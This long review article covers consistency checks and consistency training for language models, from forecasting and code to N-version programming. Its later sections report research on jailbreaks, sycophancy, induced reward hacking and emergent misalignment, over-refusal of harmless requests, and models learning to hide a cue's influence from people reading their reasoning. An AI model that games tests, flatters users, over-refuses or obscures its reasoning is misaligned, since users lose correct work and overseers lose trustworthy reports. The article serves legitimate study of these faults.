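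GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were asked to forecast events such as whether women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035. Follow-up questions covered the probability of the opposite outcome, reworded the original question, or tested a different rule. For example, forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record shouldn't rise from one year to a later one. The table shows how often the forecasts strongly violated each rule, meaning by more than 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale.

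| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Forecasts move in the right direction over time | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) P(B) = P(B given A) P(A) | 68.6 | 58.8 |

Fluri and colleagues conclude that harder checks could continue to expose errors as models improve, since GPT-4 did little better than its predecessor on Bayes' rule. But violations of Bayes' rule are scored by the square root of the difference between its two sides, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, compared with 0.2 for the check on an event and its opposite. The high violation rates for Bayes' rule may therefore partly reflect a stricter threshold.

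Fluri and colleagues also sent exactly the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

These checks also show the minimum size of the error. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 70% and its opposite 50%. These add up to 120%, but the correct probabilities must add up to 100%, so the two errors total at least 20 percentage points. At least one forecast is off by 10 points or more, though as with programs, the check doesn't show which one.

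### Errors that people can recognise but not correct

Chess is a good test of what such checks can prove, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. On a board with no pawns and no castling rights, rotating the position does not change who should win. Fluri and colleagues gave Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, 200,000 such positions in several orientations. Its evaluations, which run from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), differed between orientations by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of the positions and by more than 0.75 for 0.02%, or about 40 positions.

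A beginner can see that at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong, although even a grandmaster might not know the correct evaluation. Some legal decisions can be checked in the same way. For 78 of 1,560 suspects in real cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail but approved it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. People may disagree about who should get bail, but few would defend favouring a suspect for having committed an extra crime.

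Finding rare errors by testing random inputs takes many attempts. A search that gradually altered the chess positions to increase the difference in evaluation found up to nine times as many severe failures as random testing. Letting Leela calculate eight times as long reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Passing a check proves much less than failing one. A forecaster that gives 50% to every question satisfies all four rules in the table, provided it also predicts the same sports record every year. Additional rules can catch it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests ten rules, one of which says that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B). For this forecaster, the product is 25%, but P(A and B) is 50%. Even a forecaster that satisfies every rule can be wrong, because false answers can be consistent with each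 other.

Paleka and colleagues nevertheless found that forecasters with fewer consistency violations tended to be more accurate. The forecasters they tested were based on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, but other rules were nearly uninformative. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy certain rules reduced its violations of those rules but not of others, and didn't improve its accuracy. Testers who use consistency as a stand-in for accuracy should therefore avoid rules that the developer has already optimised for.

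To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues express them as a betting profit. If a model puts both an event and its opposite at 60%, someone can sell it a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. Their measure assumes a market in which prices change as people trade, so it gives more weight to violations near 0% and 100%. This makes sense because doubling a 1% risk of disaster matters more than raising a 50% chance to 51%. For an event and its opposite, answers of 50% and 60% miss the required total of 100% by 10 points, as do answers of 89% and 1%, but the 89% and 1% pair scores between five and six times higher.

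In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the incoherence of a model's stock-market forecasts by computing the largest profit that bets on them could guarantee. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. The calculation doesn't require knowing what the stocks later did.

The newest models pass most of the simple checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. By this law, a part with a 60% chance of coming from machine A, where 10% of parts are faulty, and a 40% chance of coming from machine B, where 5% are faulty, must have an 8% chance of being faulty. The models had to infer the equivalent of the machine from records in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average discrepancies equivalent to about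 2 and 3 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

The remaining failures occurred when a model had to reason through such a hidden cause. They suggest, more strongly than the 2023 figures do, that harder rules remain useful as models improve. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

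### What the checks cost and when to take a vote

The table shows what each method needs for one task or question, with the settings from the experiments.

| Method | Text to generate | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic prompt testing | 5 paraphrases and 6 programs | 120 program runs |
| Incoherence | 10 programs | Up to 2,000 program runs |
| Semantic entropy | 10 answers | 18 to 90 entailment judgments |
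| Event and its opposite | 2 forecasts | One addition |

Running a short program takes almost no compute, so for code most of the compute goes to generating the programs. Each entailment judgment needs a model call, and the number of calls depends on how many of the answers differ in meaning. If all ten answers mean the same, each new answer is compared with only one group. If all ten differ, there are 45 pairs to compare in both directions. The logical check takes the least compute, but it applies only to questions with a suitable logical relation. Fluri and colleagues also repeated each forecast and took the median, which requires more model calls.

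A tester who has several answers to the same question can return the most common one, which is called majority voting. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time, but if the model gets it right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. If half the questions are of each kind, voting leaves the overall accuracy unchanged at 50%.

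Voting works better when a model's wrong answers are spread across many different mistakes. If 40% of its answers are right and the rest are split evenly among six mistakes, each mistake gets only 10%, and with enough samples the right answer will almost always win. *UCoder* (2025) applies this idea to programs. Correct programs give identical outputs, while faulty ones tend to fail in different ways, so it treats the largest group of programs with matching outputs as probably correct. Voting fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gives the right answer, as can happen with a question about a popular misconception.

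In Wang and Zhu's experiment, the majority would have been an unreliable replacement for the tested program. Switching to it whenever the method flagged a program could have fixed at most 18 wrong programs while replacing up to 12 correct ones. If every fix had worked, the net gain would have been about six programs out of 164.

Voting also hides disagreement among the answers. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, voting returns the answer from the group of seven, just as it would if all ten had agreed. Where a wrong answer is worse than none, the system can return the most common answer only if the semantic entropy is low. Detecting a disagreement also takes fewer samples than resolving one. Comparing two programs was enough to reveal 40% of the MBPP tasks on which GPT-4o made errors, but when two programs disagree, there is no majority to choose between them.

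## When the answers agree and are wrong

Comparing a model's programs with each other can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how common such mistakes are. They looked for tasks on which ten programs from one model all behaved alike and were all wrong, an outcome they call detrimental semantic collapse.

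### One list, two readings

One MBPP task is to write a function that returns the maximum value in a list of mixed types. For the list [3, "b", 7.5, 5], the description fits both 7.5, the largest number, and 5, the largest whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, but the official tests require the largest whole number.

Many programmers would probably have chosen 7.5 too, so "wrong" here means different from what the task's author wanted. That is still a problem for the user, who can't tell from ten identical programs that the model made a choice.

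To detect collapse, Richter and Papadakis generate programs one at a time, run each on the official test inputs and stop as soon as one gives a different output. If ten in a row match, the task has collapsed. The collapse is benign if the programs pass the official tests and detrimental if they fail, so nobody can tell which it is without those tests.

A sample of ten programs can miss a rare second reading of a task. To have 95% confidence of finding a reading that appears in 1% of programs, one needs about 300 programs per task. The researchers estimate this would cost $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

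### How often the programs agree on a mistake

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at temperature 0.8. With the original descriptions, detrimental collapse affected about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks, depending on the model. A single program from GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on 24.1% of the MBPP tasks, and all ten programs were wrong in the same way on 11.1%, so comparing the ten would have missed nearly half of these failures. Generating 25 programs instead of ten lowered the 11.1% to 8.5%.

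The researchers then used the deliberately flawed descriptions from the studies by Larbi, Akli and their colleagues. Detrimental collapse rose to between 23% and 55% on MBPP, up to 5.5 times the original rate. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results as percentages of tasks, except for the last column, which is calculated from the two before it.

| Flawed descriptions | Agree and wrong, original | All ten agree, flawed | Agree and wrong, flawed | Wrong when all ten agree (%) |
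|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11.1 | 50.3 | 23.0 | 46 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11.1 | 56.1 | 32.3 | 58 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.1 | 57.1 | 49.7 | 87 |
| HumanEval, vague | 3.0 | 76.2 | 11.0 | 14 |
| LiveCodeBench, vague | 32.4 | 53.3 | 31.9 | 60 |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the programs were still more likely to be right when all ten agreed (54%) than when they didn't (about 18%). But a developer who accepted every unanimous result would have been wrong almost half the time.

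As in the study by Larbi and colleagues, some of the programs counted as wrong may follow a reasonable reading of the flawed description. When the researchers replaced LiveCodeBench's official inputs with 1,000 generated ones, Claude's rate of detrimental collapse on the vague descriptions fell by about half. They think the new inputs better matched the model's interpretation of the task. Whatever the reason, many of the programs that had seemed identical behaved differently on the new inputs. On the other task sets, generated inputs slightly raised the rate of detrimental collapse.

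### Why a vote can't fix a shared mistake

Suppose a model writes five programs, and each is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The probability that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

All five are right 33% of the time and all wrong only 0.03% of the time, so five matching programs are almost certainly right.

Now suppose all five programs are based on the same interpretation of the task, and that interpretation has a 0.2 probability of being wrong. The majority is then wrong 20% of the time, and the programs all agree, so the developer gets no warning.

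Real models probably fall between these extremes. Suppose all the programs are wrong on the same 10% of tasks and make independent errors on the rest, and each is wrong 20% of the time overall. A majority vote of five programs is then wrong about 11% of the time. Adding more programs can't bring this below 10%.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a voting system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Its supporters hoped that versions written separately would rarely fail on the same input.

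Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They could not discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, then ran on a million more inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

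The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at each version's own rate would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

Some students had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these students left out 180. But versions can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails only on a random tenth of those. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. They will instead fail together on about 100 in a million, because all their failures are on the hard inputs.

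### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programming process was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much variety. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before final acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

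The researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. They pointed out that voting compares outputs, so it matters whether versions fail on the same input, not whether their faults are identical. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed to test this. UCLA's specification was longer partly because it prescribed algorithms, which leaves less room for variety. A NASA-led study of 20 versions from four universities had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it.

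Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on whether versions fail independently. A stricter process might still reduce shared failures, but the critics offered no controlled comparison to show it. Voting still helped in the experiment, according to Knight and Leveson's figures. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average group of three failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about one.

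This gap matters most for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming failures are independent at the reliability such systems need.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, systems that let a model write, run and revise code. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Over half of these 48 never failed on a further million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

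Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all three. This mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in all three languages.

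Voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, or by about two-thirds. This is a smaller reduction than in 1986, when voting in groups of three removed about 94% of the failures in the students' programs. More than half of the 387 also comes from one very unreliable program, which the other two could outvote. Voting did not correct the geometry mistake when two programs in a group shared it.

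### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models often choose the same wrong answer, so using models from several companies may not prevent shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

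Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors, but models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this similarity. If the official answer is wrong, two good models may both give the right one and appear to share a mistake. Random choice is also a low baseline for agreement, because people and models both pick some wrong options more often than others.

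A majority vote can still fail when a wrong option is plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports a similar result for TruthfulQA questions with a plausible false option. The majority chose that option 36.4% of the time, and the best single model chose it 33.7% of the time.

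Developers also use panels of models to judge other models' answers, and these panels have the same weakness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider.

The pattern is different for code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Overall, voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but at most 27% when all the programs came from one model.

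Nogueira and colleagues found that when models wrote code, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice result. On a scale where 0 means independence, the failures of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, compared with 2.40 for two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The results probably differ because Nogueira's team compared which tests the programs failed, while Kim's team compared which wrong option the models chose. Whether stronger models err more alike therefore seems to depend on the task and the measure.

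Making a model larger doesn't seem to reduce the errors it repeats when asked the same question several times. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but as many repeated errors or more.

Comparing programs from different models may be more useful for finding a disagreement than for settling it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites tests on ambiguous programming tasks in which two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and two programs from different models on 57%. A developer who compares programs from several models therefore has a better chance of noticing that a description can be read in two ways than one who uses a single model.

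Choosing the most common output can also waste the variety that several models provide. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) describes a "popularity trap", in which this approach favours widely shared mistakes. A selection method that favoured diversity achieved up to 95% of what a perfect choice among the candidates would have.

### Asking the user

Richter and Papadakis simulated a user clarifying which reading they meant. Whenever GPT-4.1-mini's programs disagreed, the model generated a question about the difference, and another language model, given the intended behaviour, answered in place of the user. This continued until all the programs agreed. The table shows the percentage of correct programs.

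| Flawed descriptions | Before questions | After questions | Original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 75.8 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 75.8 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 75.8 |
| HumanEval, vague | 71.4 | 82.9 | 84.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, vague | 25.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 |

Asking questions recovered most of the loss on HumanEval but less than half of it on MBPP. The model asks a question only when the programs disagree, so the method missed every case of detrimental collapse, including the 23% of ambiguous MBPP tasks where it occurred. Even when the programs disagree, the question may not address the misreading. For example, if two programs misread the task in the same way and differ only in how they handle an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists.

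*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* reports that a single round of questions raised detrimental collapse on MBPP to between 37% and 77%. Each conversation ended only when all the programs agreed, so every task that was still wrong at the end counted as collapsed by definition. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the questions made the programs worse, and the share of correct programs rose.

The model could instead look for gaps in the description before it writes any code. This wouldn't depend on disagreement, but the models that Larbi and colleagues tested were poor at recognising unclear descriptions. Comparing programs from several models should also lead to more questions, although the simulation didn't test this.

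### Tests from the requirement and other kinds of check

A single worked example, such as an input of [3, "b", 7.5, 5] with an output of 5, would have resolved the ambiguity in the list task. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller losses on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench to the examples in their task descriptions. The comparison is rough, because the task sets also differ in difficulty and in how their descriptions became vague.

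An example helps because it specifies the expected output. The 1,000 generated inputs in the same study had no expected outputs, so they could reveal differences between programs but not a mistake that all the programs shared. If the model also writes the expected outputs, it may repeat the same misreading in the tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which model-written test suites mirrored the models' own error patterns. The expected outputs should therefore come from the user or the written requirement.

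Human testers can also miss what the programmers missed. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures.

A method that is unlikely to repeat the original mistake can also help. *Too Consistent to Detect* describes an error detector that combines the internal activity of the model that answered with that of a second model. Four existing types of detector performed poorly on repeated errors, and this one caught significantly more of them in three families of models. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* describes work in which having models state a requirement in formal logic instead of code revealed their disagreements.

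Factual claims can be checked against a trusted source. *JuryProbe* (2026) measured how often panels of judge models without references accepted false claims. All the judges missed the same false claim about 3 times as often as expected by chance in one of the two main tests, and about 18 times as often in the other. The paper proposes checking cases at risk of such false agreement against trusted references.

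A tester can check some answers directly, however many programs agree on them. In the coding-agent experiment, a faulty program would report that the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The tester can refute this by measuring their distances from (5, 0), which are 5, 5 and 1.

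## Training models to answer consistently

Developers can also use disagreement between answers to train a model. Ordinary fine-tuning scores each answer separately, by comparing it with an example or giving it a reward. Pres and colleagues argue that this can miss faults such as sycophancy, because each answer may look reasonable by itself. For instance, if a model praises a user's weak argument, the praise alone doesn't show whether the model would have criticised the same argument if the user had disliked it.

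### Scoring answers in pairs

Let x₁ and x₂ be two related inputs, and y₁ and y₂ a model's answers to them. A consistency function φ gives the pair a score of 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Pres and colleagues propose training the model to make the average score as high as possible:

E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)], where y₁ ~ p_θ(· | x₁) and y₂ ~ p_θ(· | x₂)

Here θ stands for the model's learned parameters, p_θ(· | x₁) for the probabilities the model gives to possible answers to x₁, and E for the average over those answers. If the two answers disagree 44% of the time, the average score is −0.44.

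The function uses two conditions: R, a relation between the inputs, and S, a relation between the outputs. A pair scores −1 only if R is true and S is false. For a paraphrase, R is true when the two inputs are the same request in different words, and S is true when the answers are equivalent. For sycophancy, S is the same, but R is true when the inputs contain the same question and reveal different user preferences. For example, the correct answer to both "Is 91 a prime number?" and "I'm fairly sure 91 is prime. Is it?" is no. If a model answers no to the first and yes to the second, the pair scores −1.

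φ does not refer to the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Pres and colleagues also think that checking whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a good one. But without a reference to the right answer, training can reinforce a mistake. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong with probability p in both wordings. Its two answers then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% when p is 60%. Small training steps that reduce disagreement will push p up towards 100%. If p starts at 40%, the same training will push it down to 0%. Training for agreement alone therefore favours the answer the model already gives more often, as a majority vote would.

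For this reason, Pres and colleagues combine the score with an ordinary training objective L:

L(θ) + λ E[φ]

λ sets how much consistency counts in training. Suppose L is the probability of a right answer, 1 − p, where p is the probability of a wrong one. If p is 60%, training lowers the error rate when λ is below 2.5 and raises it when λ is higher. If the model is almost always wrong, λ has to be below about 0.5. This protection only works for questions where the developer has some way to recognise a right answer.

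The ordinary objective also has to rule out trivial solutions, such as answering every request with "I can't help with that", which is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues suggest also rewarding helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they accept that strict constraints could hurt performance on tasks where the answer should depend on context.

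### Matching answers or internal activity

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared two methods of training models to answer consistently, using four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired each plain prompt with a version that adds an irrelevant cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

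In output matching, which other researchers had developed earlier, the model first answers the plain prompt. Training then raises the probability of that same answer, y, to the wrapped prompt by minimising

−log p_θ(y | wrapped prompt)

Activation matching instead compares the numbers that the model computes internally for each token at each layer. If h is the list of these numbers at token t and layer l, training minimises the average over t and l of

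‖h_θ(wrapped prompt) − h_start(plain prompt)‖²

where h_start comes from the model before training. Matching every token made training unstable, so the researchers matched only the tokens at the end that the two prompts have in common.

Before training any models, the researchers tested whether this could work by copying a model's internal activations from the plain prompt into the model while it read the wrapped one. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

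Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally on multiple-choice questions. Output matching did not lower accuracy on the same questions when the cue was absent, and accuracy rose slightly for two of the models.

The results were more mixed for jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get the model to answer it, such as a role-playing game. On one set of harmful requests, output matching reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table shows averages over two sets of attacks and over two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

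| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| Output matching | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both | 6.6 | 75.7 |

Output matching stopped far more attacks but made the model refuse more harmless requests. The training data may explain the extra refusals. The researchers used only examples where the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, so every target answer was a refusal, and a model that refused everything would have fitted the data well. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless requests to the data to help, but they didn't test this. Ordinary users would see a smaller increase in refusals, because few of their requests resemble the ones in the test.

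The researchers chose examples with good answers to the plain prompt because both methods depend on the model behaving well on that prompt. They warn that if it doesn't, the methods could make it consistently unsafe.

### Fine-tuning on paraphrases

Choi fine-tuned three small models on questions from RoParQ, the multiple-choice paraphrase test. Each training example contained a question and a paraphrase of it. Choi instructed the models to restate the question, write a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and check that they would choose the same option for both.

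The table shows the consistency scores converted back into the average standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, in percentage points, so a lower figure means more consistent answers.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Variation before | Variation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
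| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Llama's large gains in consistency are partly suspect because Choi built the test from questions that Llama had answered inconsistently before training. Almost any change to the model could have made it look more consistent on them. This problem doesn't apply to Mistral and Qwen, whose gains were much smaller.

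### Could the same training work for code?

None of these studies trained a model to write programs that behave the same way when a task is described in different words, but the objective would also apply to this task. R would require that the two descriptions be equivalent, and S would require that the programs give the same outputs on a set of test inputs.

A test suite would provide the ordinary objective L and rule out trivial solutions, such as a program that prints 0 for every task. Without tests, the training would reinforce any misreading of a task that most of the model's programs share. Identical wrong programs are already common on some task sets.

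### Training models that already have a fault

Two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when the model's starting behaviour is bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults:

| Fault | How the researchers induced it | How they tested for it |
|---|---|---|
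| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | About 1,000 examples of cheating on harmless tasks | 24 tasks, including coding tasks where the model could hard-code the expected outputs |
| Emergent misalignment (bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow task) | 3,000 examples of subtly risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world |
| Sycophancy | About 20 problems about greatest common divisors, in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | Similar problems in which the user's answer is wrong |
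| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" goes with a good rating | Reviews in which it doesn't |

Africa and Mani then applied seven methods, including output matching and activation matching. In the other five, the model generated answers to new prompts, and a procedure selected or improved those answers before the model trained on them. One kept an answer only if it agreed with the model's answer in another format. Others chose the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, or had the model revise its own draft. Africa and Mani call all seven methods consistency training, although most of the five don't compare answers to related inputs.

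The control models were trained on their own most probable answers, without selection. The table shows how often each fault occurred before the second round of training and the average change afterwards, in percentage points.

| Fault | Rate before (%) | Activation matching | Output matching | Average of the other five | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | −9.1 | −7.1 |
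| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | +18.8 | +10.0 | +4.2 | −0.7 |

Results varied widely between runs, so the researchers also counted how many runs reduced each fault. Emergent misalignment fell in 115 of 160 runs and reward hacking in 111 of 175, but sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174. In the other 131, sycophancy rose or stayed the same. For output matching alone, the rise in sycophancy could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs.

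The large drops in the two matching columns may come partly from damage to the models. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, models scored 28.2% after activation matching and 25.7% after output matching, barely better than guessing. A badly damaged model may also lose the ability to cheat, and it might agree with a user's wrong arithmetic because it can't do the sum. The paper gives a score of about 52% for the other five methods, but this figure is doubtful because another table, which groups the same 482 runs by model instead of by method, has scores that average only about 33%.

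Irpan and colleagues used the same two methods and saw no such collapse, so it probably isn't inevitable. The difference may come from the models or from how the two groups trained them.

### Why would one fault shrink and another grow?

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens whatever behaviour stays the same when the prompt, format or sampling changes. They describe reward hacking as brittle because the model cheats differently on each task, whereas agreeing with the user works almost everywhere.

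An example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model cheats in 76% of its answers to a task, in ten equally common ways, and gives the same honest answer the other 24% of the time. Each way of cheating accounts for only 7.6% of answers, so the honest answer is the most common one, and training for agreement favours it. If the model cheated in only one way, that answer would be the most common, and the same training would make it cheat more.

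To support this explanation, the researchers gave identical prompts to an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This is weak evidence, because problems about common divisors all look alike, so answers to them would vary less even without sycophancy. The researchers also compared two models, while the explanation is about how one model's behaviour changes between prompts.

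In the control, training on unselected answers lowered reward hacking almost as much as the five selection methods did on average, so most of that drop may have nothing to do with agreement. Africa and Mani think the main cause is a general shift in the model's answers when it trains on its own output. Sycophancy didn't rise in the control, which suggests that selecting or revising answers contributed to its growth. But answers with higher selection scores were mostly no more likely to show a fault than those with lower scores, so picking the highest-scoring answer should have had little effect. The researchers say a complete causal explanation is still missing.

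In models with 70 billion parameters, however, reward hacking fell in none of the ten runs and rose by an average of 23 points. Larger models may cheat more uniformly, which would fit the explanation, but the researchers suggested this after seeing the result, and the runs covered only two models.

### Fixing the fault first

Supporters of consistency training can reply that nobody should apply it to a model that agrees with wrong answers 78% of the time. Irpan and colleagues started from models that usually behaved well and removed the bad examples. Africa and Mani give this as the reason their results on sycophancy differ, saying that their own models' answers to the plain prompts often contained the fault already. This explanation doesn't fit their own example very well, because the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with. The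 damage to the models could explain the rise in sycophancy even if no target answers were sycophantic.

The results for the five selection methods give better evidence for fixing faults first. The methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and retesting the model afterwards, but developers can only remove faults that someone has noticed.

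The other reply is to train for correctness at the same time. This should work for greatest common divisors, which a computer can check. It is harder for advice or opinions, where developers often use a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer. When Africa and Mani let a reward model choose the training answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose by 1.5 points on average. People often like answers that agree with them, so a reward based on their preferences may not penalize sycophancy.

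It is unclear how far these results apply to models in ordinary use. The researchers induced sycophancy with about 20 arithmetic examples and tested it on similar arithmetic, which is very different from flattering someone's business plan. Faults in such models are usually rarer and may be less uniform. The experiment does show that training a model on its own answers can change its behavior in ways that depend on the fault, so developers can't assume that such training is harmless.

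### Following a cue without mentioning it

Output matching may have another side effect. The answer to a plain prompt never mentions a cue, because the prompt contains none, so training the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt also teaches it not to mention the cue. The model may learn this without learning to ignore the cue, and people who read its reasoning would then miss the cue's influence.

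*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The paper measured how often each model mentioned a cue in the prompt when adding that cue had switched its answer to the one the cue suggested. Both models mentioned the cue substantially less often after output matching. Training on two copies of the plain prompt had no comparable effect, so fine-tuning by itself wasn't the cause.

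Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model follows the cue. Suppose it chooses the suggested answer in 40% of runs with the cue and in 5% without it. If T is 1 for a run that chooses the suggested answer and 0 for any other, the reward for a run with the cue is

−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

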